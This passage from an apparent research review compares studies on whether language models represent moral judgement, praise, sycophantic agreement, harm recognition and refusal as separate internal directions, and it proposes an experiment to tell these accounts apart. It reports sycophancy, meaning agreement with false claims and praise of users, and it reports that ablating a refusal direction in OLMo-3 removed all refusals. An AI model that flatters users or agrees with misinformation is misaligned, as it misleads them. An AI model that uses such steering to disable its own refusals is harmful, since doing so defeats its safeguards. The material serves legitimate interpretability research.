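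Confounded examples are an unlikely cause, because the tests don't overlap and the researchers built the grammar vector from ordinary sentences with no moral content. The mixing also occurred inside the models, not only in their ratings. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar vectors had a correlation of 0.75. When the researchers reversed the moral component of the activations, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Reversing a component is a large change, but it did not affect control tasks such as rating the sizes of animals.

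Cho and colleagues reject superposition as the cause because entanglement did not decrease with model size. This argument is not very convincing, since larger models may also represent more features. In their main results, price ratings correlated positively with morality in all 12 models, which came from several developers. This consistent sign is better evidence against superposition. Base models showed the same entanglement, so it did not require chat training. The researchers suggest that it comes from the many uses of words such as "good" in training text.

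If the models had a single shared sense of "good", grammar and price should also have affected the moral ratings, but they hardly did. The moral contrasts may have been too strong, since donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine are easy to judge whatever the spelling. The study gives moderate support to systematic sharing through associations in text, but it concerns kinds of value rather than alignment properties, and the largest commercial models did not show the effect in their ratings.

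### Separating kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for separation. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could already answer, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer praised the user. They then steered for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, one at a time. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

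| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The evidence is strong that praise is represented separately from agreement. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement in every layer, and steering agreement in a separate test on long conversations did not change praise. This also explains how a "sycophancy" vector that mixes the two can change both at once, even though they don't share a representation.

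It is less certain that sycophantic and genuine agreement are represented separately, because the main test could hardly have detected a shared representation. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one. If both vectors acted on a single agreement feature, increasing it would make the model accept false claims but could barely raise its already high agreement with true ones, while decreasing it would make the model reject true claims but could barely lower its agreement with false ones. A single feature would therefore produce the same pattern of small side effects.

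The angles have a similar explanation. Suppose the model has one feature $a$ for agreeing and a perpendicular feature $t$ for whether the claim is true. Sycophantic agreement then lies along $a - t$ and genuine agreement along $a + t$, with a cosine of

$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|t\|^2}.$$

If $t$ is weak in early layers, the cosine there is close to 1. If $t$ grows to 93% of the length of $a$, the cosine falls to 0.07, as the cosine did at layer 25. The directions for the two kinds of agreement would then be nearly perpendicular, even though they share both underlying features.

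A harder test, using TruthfulQA questions, avoids part of the problem. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. The sycophantic vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour, and the genuine vector changed its target 2.9 times as much. This supports partial separation. A simple further check would be to add the genuine vector and measure agreement with false claims.

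### Recognising harm and refusing

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual mixture-of-experts model used different representations for harm and refusal. The signal that a request was harmful was clearest in the middle layers, while the change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. The harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 did not carry through to the output.

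Interventions on separately represented properties can also interfere when one property depends on the other. If refusal depends on recognising harm, an intervention that weakens recognition will weaken refusal too, even if the two share no direction.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 7B. For each of 42 pairs of matched requests, he copied parts of the activation from one request to the other and measured how much of the difference in behaviour this transferred. As the copied part grew from a single harm direction to a broader moral subspace, the effect on moral judgement kept increasing, but the effect on refusal levelled off. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and changed the moral-judgement score by only 0.02.

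This is fairly strong evidence that OLMo-3 separates refusal from moral judgement. But refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. A vector for moral judgement may therefore disturb refusal more in Llama than in OLMo.

The difference could come from when models learn each property. OLMo's moral subspace formed during pretraining, and later training only rotated it. Its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model, so chat training built most of it. If this is typical, side effects between personality traits should be fairly similar across models trained on similar text, while side effects on refusal should depend more on each developer's chat training.

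### An experiment to tell the accounts apart

A decisive experiment needs purified vectors and models that share no weights. It could test sycophantic agreement and refusal as follows.

1. Train ten small models from scratch on the same data with different random seeds, then give them identical chat training.
2. Write examples that vary agreement and refusal independently, with equal numbers of each combination. Build every vector twice from different examples to measure noise.
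3. Steer within the normal range of activations, and repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.
4. Score each property on prompts that do not involve the other, at starting rates well away from 0% and 100%. Use log-odds to limit competition between outputs.
5. Test all four versions needed to calculate the interaction, as well as each side effect.
6. Repeat the steering while holding the persona component fixed, and again while holding the outputs of the suspected shared heads at their unsteered values.

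The accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | Accidental overlap | Shared trait or persona | Shared circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the side effect across seeds | Varies | Same | Same if training rebuilds the circuit |
| Size with purified vectors | Small, in proportion to the cosine | Substantial | Substantial, even at a low cosine |
| Persona component held fixed | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |
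| Shared heads held fixed | Little change | May shrink if the persona acts through them | Shrinks |

If the sign of a side effect were random, three models would all show the same sign one time in four, so a typical study of three models cannot rule out chance. Ten models would all agree only about one time in 500. The models could be small, because the test is of consistency, not of the largest systems' abilities, though the result might not hold at larger scales.

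A second set of ten models could test where a shared trait comes from. Their pretraining text would include many stories about characters who are agreeable but firmly refuse to cause harm. If associations in text produce the side effect, it should weaken or reverse in these models. If it instead depends on how each model happens to pack its features, the stories should make no consistent difference.
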